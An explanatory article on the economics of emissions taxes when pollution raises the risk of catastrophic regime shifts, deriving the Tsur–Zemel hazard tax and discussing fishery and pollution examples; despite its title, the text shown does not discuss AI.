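# Optimal emissions taxes when pollution raises the risk of catastrophe, and what they imply for AI

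## How can pollution raise the chance of a catastrophe?

Some pollution does little harm while it builds up but raises the chance of an abrupt, lasting change for the worse. Greenhouse gases are the best-known example. They warm the planet gradually, and they may also push parts of the climate system into a state that is hard to reverse. Ecologists call such a change a regime shift, and climate economists usually call it a tipping point. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, list other examples: clear lakes that fill with nutrients and turn murky, coral reefs that algae take over, and grassland that gives way to woods. Recovery can be slow or fail altogether. The cod of the northwest Atlantic collapsed in the early 1990s, recovered modestly between 2005 and 2016 and then stalled. To (2025), in *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift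 and Hysteresis*, writes that this history fits what ecologists call hysteresis, where restoring the old state takes a larger stock than keeping it would have taken.

Economists ask how much such pollution a society should allow, and what emissions tax would lead firms and households to emit that amount. To frame the question, they imagine a planner who controls everyone's emissions and wants to maximize the welfare of the whole population.

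### Stock pollutants and the ordinary tax

A stock pollutant is one that lingers. Emissions add to the stock and natural decay removes part of it, so that, with Q for the stock, e for emissions per year and δ for the rate of decay,

Q̇ = e − δQ,

where the dot means the change per unit of time. If emissions run at 10 units a year and 2% of the stock decays each year, the stock climbs towards 500 units, the level at which decay removes 10 units a year as well. Half of any single unit is still there 35 years after its release.

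The standard remedy for pollution is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. It equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. Oates and Baumol (1975), in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, called the case for such charges very compelling, at least in principle, because they make each polluter face the social cost of his decisions. A unit of a stock pollutant does harm for as long as it lingers, so calculating the tax requires a discount rate, the rate at which the weight on future welfare falls with distance in time. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a gain or loss 50 years away counts for about 22% of the same gain or loss today. Suppose a tonne of some pollutant does one dollar of damage in its first year and proportionately less as it decays at 2% a year. The tax is then the discounted sum of all its damage, 1/(0.03 + 0.02), or 20 dollars.

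If a tonne does no damage unless a catastrophe occurs, the same calculation gives a tax of zero. Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, gave examples of this kind. She described radioactive waste as relatively harmless up to a certain level and deadly beyond it, and she expected a slight loss of stratospheric ozone to do little but a large one to change the climate severely. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Regulating Environmental Threats*, modelled the pure case, in which neither the emissions nor the stock does any immediate harm and the stock matters only because it affects the odds of an abrupt event. Measurable damage then stays at zero unless the event occurs, so a regulator who waits for it will charge nothing during the period when a tax could help.

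### Hazard and survival

To put a price on something that may never happen, economists need a way to write down its odds. They borrow one from the study of lifetimes. The hazard rate, written h, is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that it has still not happened by time t, and it follows from the hazard rate:

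S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

At a constant hazard of 1% a year, the accumulated hazard over 50 years is 0.5, so the probability of survival is exp(−0.5), or about 61%, and the chance of an event is about 39%. The chance is below 50% because each year's 1% applies only if the event has not already happened. The average wait is 1/h, where h is the annual hazard, which gives 100 years here. Polasky and colleagues interpret the average wait as a measure of a system's resilience.

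The hazard is endogenous when people's behaviour changes it. In most of the pollution models, the hazard h(Q) depends on the stock of pollution Q, and the marginal hazard h′(Q) is the increase in the hazard from one more unit of stock. In *The management of fragile resources*, for example, Tsur and Zemel (2015) assume that each unit of pollution adds one percentage point a year to the hazard. Their stock can settle anywhere between 0.4 and 20 units, depending on how much of its income society spends on abatement, so the hazard can range from 0.4% to 20% a year. They chose these figures for a numerical exercise, not as estimates for an actual pollutant.

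A positive hazard does not make the catastrophe inevitable. Reed and Echavarría Heras note in *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources* that a resource may survive for ever if the accumulated hazard stays finite. Suppose a society stops all emissions when the hazard is 1% a year, and the hazard then falls by 2% a year as the stock decays. The accumulated hazard never exceeds 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, so the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is 39%. If the society instead held the stock constant, the chance would reach 39% within 50 years, and the catastrophe would be certain in the long run.

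### What the planner adds up

The value of a plan is the discounted sum of the welfare it yields from now on. A catastrophe would split that sum into the welfare the plan provides before the event and the welfare still possible afterwards. Economists call the second part, measured at the moment the catastrophe strikes, the post-event value and write it φ. Since the date of the event is unknown, the planner averages over all possible dates, weighting each by its probability.

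How much welfare remains after a catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe. In Cropper's model, consumption and welfare fall to zero. In Polasky and colleagues' model of a fishery, one kind of shift wipes out the fish, while another leaves them alive but growing more slowly. Tsur and Zemel also consider events that can recur, such as severe hurricanes or forest fires, each of which imposes a one-off penalty and leaves the future risk unchanged. An event with a post-event value, φ, of zero is a doomsday event. A scale of welfare has no natural zero, so setting φ to zero also means choosing which standard of living has zero value. Tsur and Zemel (2015) assign zero to a small income that covers only essential consumption.

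The shadow price of a stock is the change in welfare from one more unit of it, expressed in consumption. For a harmful stock it is negative, and economists often drop the minus sign and call it a shadow cost. In Cropper's model, the shadow cost is the future welfare that people lose when the pollution stock rises by a unit. On the best path, the last bit of consumption adds as much welfare today as its pollution takes away later. Because the shadow cost counts future losses, it can be large even for a pollutant that has never hurt anyone.

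The simplest case is a constant hazard and a doomsday event. Welfare at time t then counts only if the world has lasted until t, which has probability exp(−ht), and the planner already weights it by exp(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. The two weights multiply, and the value of the plan is

V = ∫₀^∞ u(t) exp(−(ρ + h)t) dt,

with u(t) for welfare at time t. So a constant hazard works exactly like a higher discount rate. With ρ at 3% and h at 1%, the planner behaves like one who faces no danger and discounts at 4%. Welfare 50 years away now counts for 14% of its present worth instead of 22%, and a steady stream of one unit of welfare a year is worth 25 units instead of 33. Polasky and colleagues compare this with mortality: a person who is more likely to die soon has less reason to save for old age. If the catastrophe leaves something behind, a term hφ joins u(t) under the integral, for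 the chance of moving to the post-event world at each moment.

A constant hazard raises the discount rate. By itself, this makes the planner care less about the future, which is one reason why a threat of catastrophe does not always call for less pollution. The planner cannot change a constant hazard, but if the hazard rises with the stock of pollution, the planner can lower the discount rate by polluting less.

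### A danger that no polluter counts

Individual firms and households have no such choice, because the hazard is a public bad. Each tonne emitted raises the risk for everyone, and the extra danger to each person does not shrink as the population grows. A firm that emits a millionth of the total can hardly change its own risk by cutting back, even if its owners are very worried about a catastrophe.

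In Tsur and Zemel's 2006 model, firms can buy energy from a polluting source, whose unit cost rises with output, or from a clean one at a constant unit cost. When both are in use, the market draws on the polluting source until its next unit costs as much as clean energy, without counting the hazard. Households know about the hazard and discount the future at ρ + h(Q), so in the doomsday case the threat gives them less reason to save. But they treat the path of Q as beyond their control, so the hazard does not affect the choice of fuel. A planner would add the shadow cost of the pollution stock to the price of polluting energy, and a tax equal to that cost would lead the market to the planner's choice.

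### Chance events and hidden thresholds

In this literature, "uncertain" can mean two things. In some models, the catastrophe is random. Pollution weakens a system, and a shock such as a dry year or a storm may then tip it. The odds depend on the stock of pollution, so a society that holds the stock steady faces the same risk every year. In other models, the catastrophe happens when pollution crosses a fixed threshold, but nobody knows where it is. If the system reacts without delay, a society that has reached some level of pollution without a catastrophe knows the threshold is higher and can safely stay at that level. Only a further rise is dangerous. Polasky and colleagues credit the economist Eric Nævdal with models of this second kind, in which a shift is possible only while people are running a resource down.

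Cropper treated both cases in one paper. In her pollution model, the critical level varies randomly from moment to moment, and a catastrophe lasts only as long as the stock exceeds that level. She insisted that this randomness was objective and did not reflect the planner's ignorance. In her model of a mineral deposit, the size of the deposit is fixed but unknown, and running out is permanent.

Reed and Echavarría Heras justify their stock-dependent hazard by remarking that threshold levels are largely unknown, which makes a hazard rate a convenient way to represent that ignorance. But a hazard rate implies that the danger persists when the stock is stable, which isn't true of a fixed threshold, even an unknown one. To's objection to hazard models is similar, because in them a resource held at a constant stock must eventually tip. He uses a fixed and known tipping point instead, which also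 lets him study recovery, and he considers the two approaches complementary. Most work on hazard taxes assumes that the catastrophe is a random event. How a planner should learn about a hidden threshold is a separate problem.

### From machines to ecosystems

The mathematics came from factory maintenance. Kamien and Schwartz (1971), in *Optimal Maintenance and Sale Age for a Machine Subject to Failure*, considered a machine that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. Its owner can spend money on maintenance to make failure less likely and can sell the machine while it still runs, but a failed machine can only be scrapped. They treated the probability of failure as a stock that changes over time, which turned a random problem into a deterministic one. *The Machine Maintenance and Sale Age Model of Kamien and Schwartz Revisited* later compared this approach with two explicitly random versions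 and confirmed that the decisions for a working machine are the same.

Cropper brought catastrophe into environmental economics five years after Kamien and Schwartz. In earlier pollution models, the best policy led to a single steady state. Her main finding was that when pollution matters only through the probability of disaster, there may be two possible steady states, one with low pollution and low consumption and one with more of both, or there may be none. This is because, past a certain point, each further unit of pollution adds less to the probability of disaster than the one before, so a society that is already very polluted may gain too little from cleaning up.

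The method that later authors took over is due to William Reed, a mathematician at the University of Victoria in Canada, who introduced Kamien and Schwartz's device to resource management in 1987, for forests at risk of fire. It works because only one thing in these models is random, the date of the collapse. For any given plan, the path of the stock up to that date is known in advance, and so is the hazard at each moment. Reed therefore carries the accumulated hazard along as a second stock. Call it y. It starts at zero, grows at the rate h(Q), and equals −log S(t), so that the survival probability is exp(−y). In the notation used above, the planner now chooses emissions to maximise

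∫₀^∞ [u + h(Q)φ] exp(−ρt − y) dt, with Q̇ = e − δQ and ẏ = h(Q).

This problem no longer involves chance, so the planner can solve it with optimal control, the standard mathematics for steering a system over time. The plan needs no revision because, before the catastrophe, the planner can learn only that it has not happened yet, which the plan already assumes. The trick would not be enough if the pollution stock itself moved at random, as Reed and Echavarría Heras point out for models with random dynamics.

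Pollution and accumulated hazard are both stocks, so each has a shadow price. Reed and Echavarría Heras show that the shadow price of the hazard, with its sign reversed, equals the value of the resource while it survives minus whatever value would remain after a collapse. This difference is the loss from a collapse, and the calculation of the emissions tax starts from it.

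## How is a tax on that chance derived, and how large is it?

Tsur and Zemel derive the tax for an economy in which the neglected hazard is the only market failure. Manufacturers use capital, labour and energy to make a single good, which people consume or invest as capital. Clean energy has a constant unit cost p, and producing x units of dirty energy costs Z(x). The marginal cost of dirty energy, Z′(x), rises with output because producers have to turn to poorer deposits.

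Without a tax, dirty producers expand until Z′(x) = p, and clean energy covers the rest of the demand. Each year the dirty source adds e(x) to the stock Q, so a planner would stop dirty production earlier, at the point where

Z′(x) + τe′(x) = p.

Here e′(x) is the extra emissions from the next unit of dirty energy, and τ is the shadow cost of the pollution stock. A tax of τ on each unit of emissions adds the same term, τe′(x), to producers' marginal costs, so they produce as much dirty energy as the planner would choose.

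### Why one tax is enough

People have to decide how much to save as well as which energy mix to use, and most of Tsur and Zemel's proof concerns saving.

For any given amount of capital, the taxed market uses the planner's mix of energy. The tax takes income from the owners of dirty energy, but the government returns the revenue to households as lump sums, payments that don't depend on what the recipient does. Households can therefore consume or invest total output minus the real cost of producing the energy, which is the same limit the planner faces. They also discount at ρ + h(Q), as the planner does, and allow for the chance that the capital they are building up will be used in the world after the event. With the same resources and the same rule for saving, households follow the same path as the planner, provided that there is only one best path, which Tsur and Zemel assume.

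The refund has to be a lump sum for this to work. If it grew with a household's savings, people would save too much to increase it. If the government threw the revenue away, households would be poorer than the planner intends.

The proof also assumes that households know the hazard. If a doomsday event would make capital worthless, people who wrongly believed the world was safe would discount at ρ alone and save more than the planner wants, and an emissions tax would not correct that. The threat of a milder catastrophe can be a reason to save. In *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth* (de Zeeuw and van der Ploeg, 2014), a climate shock lowers productivity, and the planner builds up extra capital to cushion the fall. The planner also levies a carbon tax proportional to the marginal hazard, which makes the shock less likely and so reduces the need for extra saving.

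### The formula for the tax

To find τ, start with the value V of the planner's best plan. It depends on the capital stock k and the pollution stock Q, and as long as the catastrophe has not happened it satisfies

ρV = u(c) − D(Q) + h(Q)(φ − V) + V_k k̇ + V_Q (e − δQ),

where V_k and V_Q are the changes in V from one more unit of capital and of pollution.

The equation works like the return on an asset. The left side is the yearly return that a planner with discount rate ρ requires from a plan worth V. The right side is the return the plan provides, which is welfare from consumption, minus the ordinary damage D(Q) that pollution does every year, minus the expected loss from a catastrophe, plus the change in value as the two stocks grow or shrink. Tsur and Zemel leave out ordinary damage, but including it changes nothing else in the derivation.

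Now suppose the economy is in a steady state, where emissions just replace what decays and capital is constant, and add one unit of pollution. The planner would respond by adjusting consumption and energy a little. Those choices were already the best available, though, so a small adjustment has no first-order effect on value, and only the direct effects remain. Writing a prime for the effect of the extra unit,

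ρV′ = −D′ + h′(φ − V) + h(φ′ − V′) − δV′.

Moving the V′ terms to one side gives the loss of welfare from the extra unit, −V′. Dividing by u′, the welfare from one more unit of consumption, converts that loss into a price:

τ = [D′ + h′(V − φ) + h(−φ′)] / [u′(ρ + h + δ)].

The top line adds up three harms from an extra unit of pollution. D′ is the ordinary damage the unit would do each year even if no catastrophe were possible. The term h′(V − φ) is the added risk, which is the rise in the yearly chance of a catastrophe times what the catastrophe would destroy. The term h(−φ′) is the worse aftermath, because any survivors would inherit the pollution and an extra unit may make their lives harder. The planner weights this harm by h, the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The added risk and the worse aftermath together make up the hazard premium, the part of the tax that exists only because emissions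 change how likely a catastrophe is or how much harm it would do.

The denominator accounts for time. A unit of pollution does harm for years, but the unit decays at rate δ and the planner discounts future harm at rate ρ. The harm also counts only if the catastrophe has not already happened, and the chance that it has not happened falls at rate h. In the earlier example without any hazard, a pollutant that did one dollar of damage in its first year had a tax of 1/(0.03 + 0.02), or 20 dollars. If the economy also faces a 1% annual chance of a doomsday event that pollution does not affect, the tax falls to 1/(0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01), or 16.67 dollars.

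A hazard can push the tax either way. The tax is higher when the hazard rises more steeply with pollution, which increases the numerator, and lower when the hazard itself is higher, which increases the denominator. This is one reason why, as Engström and Gars (2019) note in reviewing earlier models, explicitly accounting for a possible catastrophe need not lead to precaution.

Adaptation can lower the tax by shrinking the loss V − φ. Tsur and Withagen (2011), in *Preparing for catastrophic climate change*, let society invest in capital that reduces or eliminates the damage if an abrupt change occurs, which raises φ. If a sea wall halved the loss from a catastrophe, the added-risk part of the tax would fall by half, other things equal.

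Recurrent events behave differently. If each one costs a fixed penalty of ψ and leaves the future risk unchanged, then φ = V − ψ and φ′ = V′. Putting these into the equation for V′ makes the terms in hV′ cancel, which leaves

τ = (D′ + h′ψ) / [u′(ρ + δ)].

This is the ordinary pollution tax, with the expected yearly loss hψ treated as one more kind of damage. The hazard no longer appears in the discount rate because the event does not end or permanently diminish anything. For example, expecting a severe hurricane every twenty years gives a region no reason to care less about the year 2100.

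### A worked example

For a doomsday event without ordinary damage, D′, φ and φ′ are all zero. In a steady state the value of the plan is V = u/(ρ + h), so the general formula reduces to the one Tsur and Zemel use, in which they call the tax β:

β = u·h′ / [u′(ρ + h)(ρ + h + δ)].

They apply it to an economy with a discount rate ρ of 0.005 and a decay rate δ of 0.006. The hazard rises with the stock towards a ceiling of 1% a year. At the planner's steady state, the hazard is 0.000101 a year, and one more unit of pollution raises it by 0.000099, or about one chance in ten thousand. The ratio u/u′ is 1.883.

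A doomsday event would then destroy a future worth 1.883/0.005101, or about 369 units of consumption. Multiplying this by the marginal hazard gives an expected first-year loss of 0.0365 from each unit of pollution. Dividing that loss by ρ + h + δ, which is 0.0111, adds up the losses over the years the unit remains and gives a tax of 3.29.

| | Unregulated market | With the hazard tax | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
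| Dirty energy | 1.5 | 0.35 | −77% |
| Clean energy | 0.43 | 1.81 | +324% |
| All energy | 1.93 | 2.16 | +12% |
| Pollution stock | 18.75 | 1.02 | −95% |
| Hazard per year | 0.00171 | 0.000101 | −94% |
| Capital | 71.8 | 105.9 | +47% |
| Consumption | 1.751 | 1.883 | +7% |
| Welfare value V | 260.9 | 371.2 | +42% |

In this example, the production costs and emissions of dirty energy follow the same curve, so a tax of 3.29 makes the marginal unit 4.29 times as expensive and cuts output by 77%. The stock falls even further because emissions rise with the square of dirty output. Tsur and Zemel calculate that the tax makes up about 77% of the full cost of the dirty input, but their figures imply revenue of only about 0.02 units a year, or 1% of consumption, because so little dirty energy is left. The price users pay for energy doesn't change, because clean energy still sets it, and the tax comes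 out of the profits on cheap deposits.

The hazard tax falls only on emissions, but it also leads households to save more because it makes the world safer. They discount the future at ρ + h, which is 0.0067 a year in the unregulated economy and 0.0051 in the regulated one. The extra capital makes everyone richer. Welfare per year rises by 8%, and the rest of the 42% gain in value comes from a longer expected future. Tsur and Zemel note that the unregulated economy runs the same risk in about 600 years as the regulated one does in 10,000.

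The 42% figure comes from comparing two steady states, so it overstates the tax's benefit to people living in the unregulated economy when the tax begins. They would have to consume less for a while to increase their capital by nearly half, and they would still face the old pollution until it decayed.

### How much the example depends on its numbers

Tsur and Zemel describe their economy as schematic, and they chose some of its parameters for convenience. One of these, the constant in their welfare function u = 3.787 − 3.565/c, where c is consumption, has a large effect on the tax. The constant would not affect any decision without a catastrophe, but with a doomsday event it sets the level of consumption at which welfare is zero.

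The model's constant sets welfare to zero at a consumption level of about 0.94, half of consumption in the regulated steady state. A permanent cut to that level would therefore be as bad as the end of the world. If welfare were zero at a quarter of steady-state consumption, a doomsday event would destroy three times as much welfare, and the tax would rise to about 9.9 with everything else fixed. The right zero point can't be inferred from market prices.

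The discount rate matters even more. It enters the doomsday formula twice, once in the value of the future that the event would destroy and once in the sum over the years the pollution lingers. Raising ρ alone from 0.5% to 3% cuts the tax by a factor of 19, from 3.29 to 0.17. A tax on ordinary damage with the same decay rate would fall by a factor of about 3. Disagreements about discounting, familiar from climate economics, therefore affect a doomsday tax much more than an ordinary one.

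### What an unavoidable risk does to the tax

If the economy also faces a 1% annual chance of a doomsday event unrelated to pollution, the marginal hazard h′ stays the same, so each unit of emissions adds just as much danger as before. But the total hazard rises about a hundredfold, from 0.000101 to 0.010101, and with everything else fixed, the tax falls by more than 80%, from 3.29 to about 0.585.

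There are two reasons for this. First, an economy that may end next year for some other reason has less future to lose, so the value at stake falls from 369 units of consumption to 125. Second, a unit of pollution emitted now raises the hazard for decades, but the other event may come first, and the added danger in later years would then no longer matter. This cuts the tax further, by almost half. For the same reasons, giving up smoking adds fewer years to the life of a man of 85 than to that of a man of 25.

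Holding everything else fixed understates the fall, because people who discount at 1.5% instead of 0.5% save less. The economy ends up with less capital and lower consumption, so a catastrophe would take away less welfare. Tsur and Zemel went on to study several dangers at once in *Coping with Multiple Catastrophic Threats*, which illustrates numerically how background threats affect the best response to a potential catastrophe.

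To set the tax, a regulator therefore needs to know how much the risk rises with emissions, not just how large the risk is. Suppose two societies each face a 1% annual chance of disaster. In one, the whole risk comes from emissions and falls as the society emits less, so a high tax may be right. In the other, the risk comes from asteroids, so the hazard tax is zero and the risk only makes the society less patient. The effect of emissions on the risk is harder to measure than the size of the risk.

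This weakening occurs only if the background event is final. If it were a recurring disaster with a fixed penalty, the hazard would cancel out of the discount rate, as it did above, and the tax on pollution would not change.

### The tax in a growing economy

In the economy described so far, income does not grow, and the best policy allows some pollution forever. The tax reduces dirty energy to a level at which the savings on energy justify the remaining danger. This result changes when income grows. *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy* (Tsur and Zemel, 2008) adds technical progress that makes labour more productive at a constant rate g. It also assumes that a catastrophe cuts consumption to a fixed level, from which consumption grows at the old rate, so the catastrophe is no longer a doomsday event.

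The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with the elasticity of marginal utility, η. A 1% rise in consumption lowers the welfare from one more unit of consumption by η%. At η = 2, someone who consumes twice as much gets a quarter of the benefit from an extra dollar.

In the long run, the hazard tax rises at the rate ηg. With η = 2 and growth of 2% a year, it rises by 4% a year and doubles about every 17 years. The price of clean energy is constant, so there comes a date when

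Z′(0) + τe′(0) = p,

that is, when even the cheapest unit of dirty energy, with tax, costs as much as clean energy. From then on nobody uses the dirty source. The stock decays towards zero, and so does the hazard. If the tax today were a tenth of what it takes to reach this point, 4% growth would get it there in about 58 years.

Without regulation, the growing economy's demand for energy rises until it exceeds what dirty producers can supply at a cost below p, the price of clean energy. From then on, they produce as much as that price allows, and the pollution stock and the hazard climb towards their maximum. The economy still grows, but because the hazard is permanently higher, it accumulates less capital than the regulated economy.

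The rate ηg follows from the general formula, which divides the welfare lost in a catastrophe, V − φ, by the welfare from an extra unit of consumption, u′. When η is above one, welfare has an upper limit. With η = 2, for instance, it takes the form 1 − 1/c, which approaches 1 as consumption rises but never reaches it. In a rich economy, V − φ therefore hardly changes from one decade to the next, while u′ keeps shrinking at the rate ηg, so the tax grows at that rate. As people get richer, they will give up more and more consumption to avoid the same loss of welfare.

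Dirty energy can save the economy at most a fixed amount, the difference between the cost of its maximum output and the cost of the same amount of clean energy. In the stationary example, that saving is 0.11 units a year, about 6% of consumption. If consumption grew at 2% a year, the same saving would be less than 1% of it after a century, and eventually it would not be worth any extra danger. Tsur and Zemel point out that faster growth and a higher η both make that happen sooner.

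### How far the result depends on its assumptions

How fast the tax rises depends on how much consumption remains after the catastrophe. Tsur and Zemel assume that consumption drops to the same level whenever the event happens, so it destroys a larger share of a richer society's income. If it instead took a fixed share, such as a third of consumption at the time, the welfare loss would shrink as people got richer, and the general formula would give a tax rising at the rate g. With 2% growth, emissions would still stop, but after about 115 years instead of 58.

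A value of η above one likewise affects the speed but not the outcome. *Climate change policy in a growing economy under catastrophic risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 2007) uses an earlier version of the model that does not require η to exceed one and assumes that consumption never recovers after the event. Its tax has one part that grows at the rate g and another that grows at ηg, and the faster-growing part sets the tax's long-run growth rate. If η is below one, that rate is g, and emissions still stop at a finite date.

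The assumption that clean energy has a constant price matters more. Tsur and Zemel admit that it is an abstraction. Research and experience may make clean energy cheaper, while a shortage of good sites may make it more expensive as its use expands. They show that the result still holds with a changing price if clean energy starts out more expensive than dirty energy and becomes permanently cheaper at some scale. But demand for energy rises without limit in a growing economy, and if the clean price rose with it, the result would depend on whether the tax rose faster. A tax rising at 4% a year would outpace a clean price rising at 1%. If the clean price rose as fast as the economy, a tax that grows only at g might not outpace it, and the cheapest dirty energy might then stay in use for good.

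Whether optimal policy ends emissions or only reduces them also depends on how the hazard behaves at low levels of pollution, where data on catastrophes are least likely to exist. Tsur and Zemel assume that the marginal hazard, h′, is positive everywhere, so even the last trace of pollution adds some danger, and a tax that rises for ever will eventually make it not worth emitting. If pollution below some level added no danger, h′ would be zero there, and so would the tax on the emissions that keep the stock at that level. A society could then go on emitting that amount for ever, however rich it became.

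Finally, the model takes growth as given, so neither the tax nor the loss of cheap energy slows it. Tsur and Zemel expect climate policy to affect growth less than it affects the hazard. But they also conclude that the complete end of emissions "surely owes to the structure of our setup", in particular the price of clean energy and the growth mechanism, and they call for extensions to test this.

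### When the atmosphere is a depletable resource

A tax can rise over time for reasons other than income growth. Hashem and Marrouch (2023), in *Polluting resource extraction and climate risk*, model fossil fuel extraction when a climatic regime shift may happen, and treat the atmosphere as a resource that emissions use up. They find that the optimal carbon tax should include a cost for the scarcity of the environment, adjusted for the uncertainty. This cost depends on how fast nature removes carbon and on the probability of the regime shift. The shadow price of the environment should also grow faster when a shift is possible, and faster still if emissions don't affect the probability of a shift.

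It may seem odd that the price rises fastest when nobody can do anything about the risk. The general formula helps to explain it. Outside a steady state, the shadow cost s = −V′, still in units of welfare, changes over time according to

ṡ = (ρ + h + δ)s − [D′ + h′(V − φ) + h(−φ′)].

Suppose first that pollution does no harm except to use up room in the atmosphere. The bracket is then zero, and without a hazard the shadow cost grows at the rate ρ + δ. For a planner to be indifferent between using a unit of room now and saving it, the unit's value must rise fast enough to offset discounting and natural decay. If a doomsday event threatens at a rate h that nobody can change, the planner might not survive to use a saved unit, so the shadow cost must rise at ρ + h + δ.

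If emissions raise the hazard, the term h′(V − φ) is positive. Unused room then lowers the hazard every year, so it is worth saving even if its price rises more slowly. In Hashem and Marrouch's model, this benefit only partly offsets the hazard's effect on discounting, so the price still rises faster than it would without risk.

In the standard theory of exhaustible resources, with a fixed amount of room for emissions and a clean substitute at a known price, a price that rises faster has to start lower. A risk beyond anyone's control makes the price of emissions rise faster, so it lowers that price at first, just as it lowers the hazard tax in the stationary economy.

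## Does the threat of catastrophe always justify less pollution?

In the model behind the hazard tax, pollution does harm only if a catastrophe happens. Without that threat nobody would have a reason to limit pollution, so any positive tax means less of it. But most uses of the environment also do harm without a catastrophe. Greenhouse gases do gradual damage long before any tipping point, and a fish caught today can't breed next year. A planner would therefore limit emissions and catches even without the threat of a catastrophe, and the threat may make those limits stricter or looser.

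The risk of losing the future makes saving for it less valuable, which is a reason to use more of a resource now. But if using less of it lowers that risk, there is a reason to hold back. Which reason is stronger depends on what the catastrophe would leave behind and how much restraint lowers the risk.

### A fishery under threat

Polasky and colleagues weigh these two forces in a model of a fishery. The stock of fish, s, grows by G₁(s) a year, and each extra unit of fish adds less to growth than the one before. The planner can sell any amount of fish at the same net price, p, so the best policy is to reach a target stock as fast as possible and stay there. The planner stops fishing when the stock is below the target, sells the surplus at once when it is above, and catches only the yearly growth when it is at the target. The model also describes pollution if s stands for environmental quality,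 which emissions use up. A larger stock then corresponds to less pollution.

Without any threat, the target fish stock s satisfies G₁′(s) = ρ. At that stock, the last unit of fish left in the water adds as much to the stock's growth as the money from selling it would earn in interest.

Now suppose that a regime shift may happen at a hazard rate h(s), which falls as the stock grows, so that h′ is negative. Leaving one more unit of fish in the water for a year still costs the planner ρp in interest. It also exposes that unit to the shift, which would change its value from p to φ′, the value of an extra unit once the shift has happened. The expected loss is h(p − φ′). In return, the unit adds growth worth pG₁′, and it lowers the chance of losing V − φ, which is worth −h′(V − φ). At the target the costs equal the benefits, and dividing by p gives

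G₁′(s) = ρ + h + h′(V − φ)/p − hφ′/p.

The larger the right-hand side, the smaller the target stock.

A shift can wipe out the fish, so that φ and φ′ are both zero, or it can leave them alive but growing more slowly, at G₂(s) a year. In either case the hazard can be fixed or depend on the stock. The table covers these four cases, using the growth functions that Polasky and colleagues plot, G₁ = s(1 − s) and G₂ = s(1 − s/0.75). The 5% discount rate and the hazards are illustrative.

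| What the shift does | Hazard per year | Condition for the target | Target stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift possible | 0 | G₁′ = ρ | 0.475 |
| Fish collapse | 0.05 | G₁′ = ρ + h | 0.45 |
| Fish collapse | 0.1(1 − s) | G₁′ = ρ + h + h′G₁/(ρ + h) | 0.587 |
| Fish collapse | 0.1 − 0.01s | G₁′ = ρ + h + h′G₁/(ρ + h) | 0.436 |
| Growth slows | 0.05 | G₁′ = ρ | 0.475 |
| Growth slows | 0.1(1 − s) | G₁′ = ρ + h′(V − φ)/p | 0.503 |

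If the planner can't change the risk of a collapse, they behave as if the discount rate were 10% instead of 5% and leave fewer fish in the water, because those fish may vanish before anyone sells them. For the same reason, the risk of a forest fire gives a landowner an incentive to cut timber sooner, as William Reed showed in 1984.

When more fish make a collapse less likely, the threat of collapse can lead the planner to keep either more fish or fewer, as the two hazards in the table show. Both are 10% a year when the stock is almost gone, but one falls to zero as the stock approaches the water's capacity, while the other never falls below 9%. Without a threat, the planner would choose a stock of 0.475. At that stock, an extra unit of fish left in the water faces an expected loss of hp a year and brings a benefit of −h′V by lowering the hazard. With p set to 1, the steep hazard makes the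 loss 0.05 and the benefit 0.24, so the planner keeps more fish. The flat hazard makes the loss 0.095 and the benefit only 0.017, so the planner fishes the stock down to 0.436. If the hazard were fixed at 9.6%, its level at that stock, the planner would keep 0.427. The wish to avoid a collapse therefore raises the stock slightly, but far too little to offset the impatience caused by the threat.

Polasky and colleagues report a similar result from Brozović and Schlenker, who varied the size of the random shocks to an ecosystem with an unknown threshold. As the shocks grew, more precaution was optimal at first. But when they became very large, precaution was no longer worthwhile because it could do little to keep the ecosystem from crossing the threshold.

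### When the fish survive

If the shift only slows growth and its hazard is fixed, the planner does nothing about it in advance, even though it cuts the best sustainable catch by a quarter, from 0.249 a year to 0.187. After the shift, the planner wants a stock of only about 0.356 and immediately sells the surplus fish at the usual price p. An extra unit of fish is therefore worth p whether or not the shift happens, so the chance of a shift gives no reason to hold more fish or fewer. Polasky and colleagues point out that any change made in advance would only reduce profit.

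This result depends on the planner being able to sell a large surplus overnight without lowering the price. If the price fell, surplus fish would be worth less after the shift than before it, and the planner would have a reason to sell some in advance. Polasky and colleagues leave prices that vary with the harvest for later work.

When a larger stock makes the slowdown less likely, only the benefit of a lower hazard remains in the condition, and it always favours restraint. Polasky and colleagues therefore find precaution in every such case. It is mild in the example, where the target rises from 0.475 to 0.503, because the planner would lose only about 0.56 from the slowdown, compared with 2.66 from a collapse of the fish under the same hazard. The hazard falls from 5.25% a year to 4.97%, which lengthens the average wait for the shift from 19 years to 20.

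Precaution can raise the long-run catch. A stock of 0.503 yields 0.25 a year, slightly more than a stock of 0.475, because fish stocks grow fastest at half the water's capacity. The planner's only sacrifice for the extra safety is about six weeks without fishing while the stock grows.

When the hazard depends on the stock, the condition can have several solutions, and the best target may then depend on the initial number of fish. Polasky and colleagues expect the results for a partial collapse to fall between those for a total collapse and those for a change in growth.

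### When pollution does more harm after the shift

In the fishery, a fixed hazard leads to more exploitation or to none of the precaution one might expect. In a pollution model, the same kind of hazard can lead to less pollution. In *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* (de Zeeuw and Zemel, 2012), people benefit from emissions, though each extra unit adds less benefit, and the pollution stock Q causes damage of γQ²/2 a year. The regime shift permanently raises the damage coefficient γ but leaves the stock unchanged.

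They find that the threat always justifies less pollution, even when nobody can influence the hazard, because pollution emitted today will still be in the environment after the shift, when it will do more harm. In an illustrative economy, the discount rate is 3%, the decay rate is 2%, and the first unit of emissions is worth 1, with each further unit worth less. The shift doubles the damage coefficient from 0.001 to 0.002. The best steady stock of pollution is 25 units without a threat and 16.7 after the shift. Before the shift, the best stock is 23.6 with a fixed hazard of 1% a year and 20.7 with a hazard of 5%. However high the fixed hazard, the stock stays above 16.7, because the planner never needs to be stricter than if the shift had already happened.

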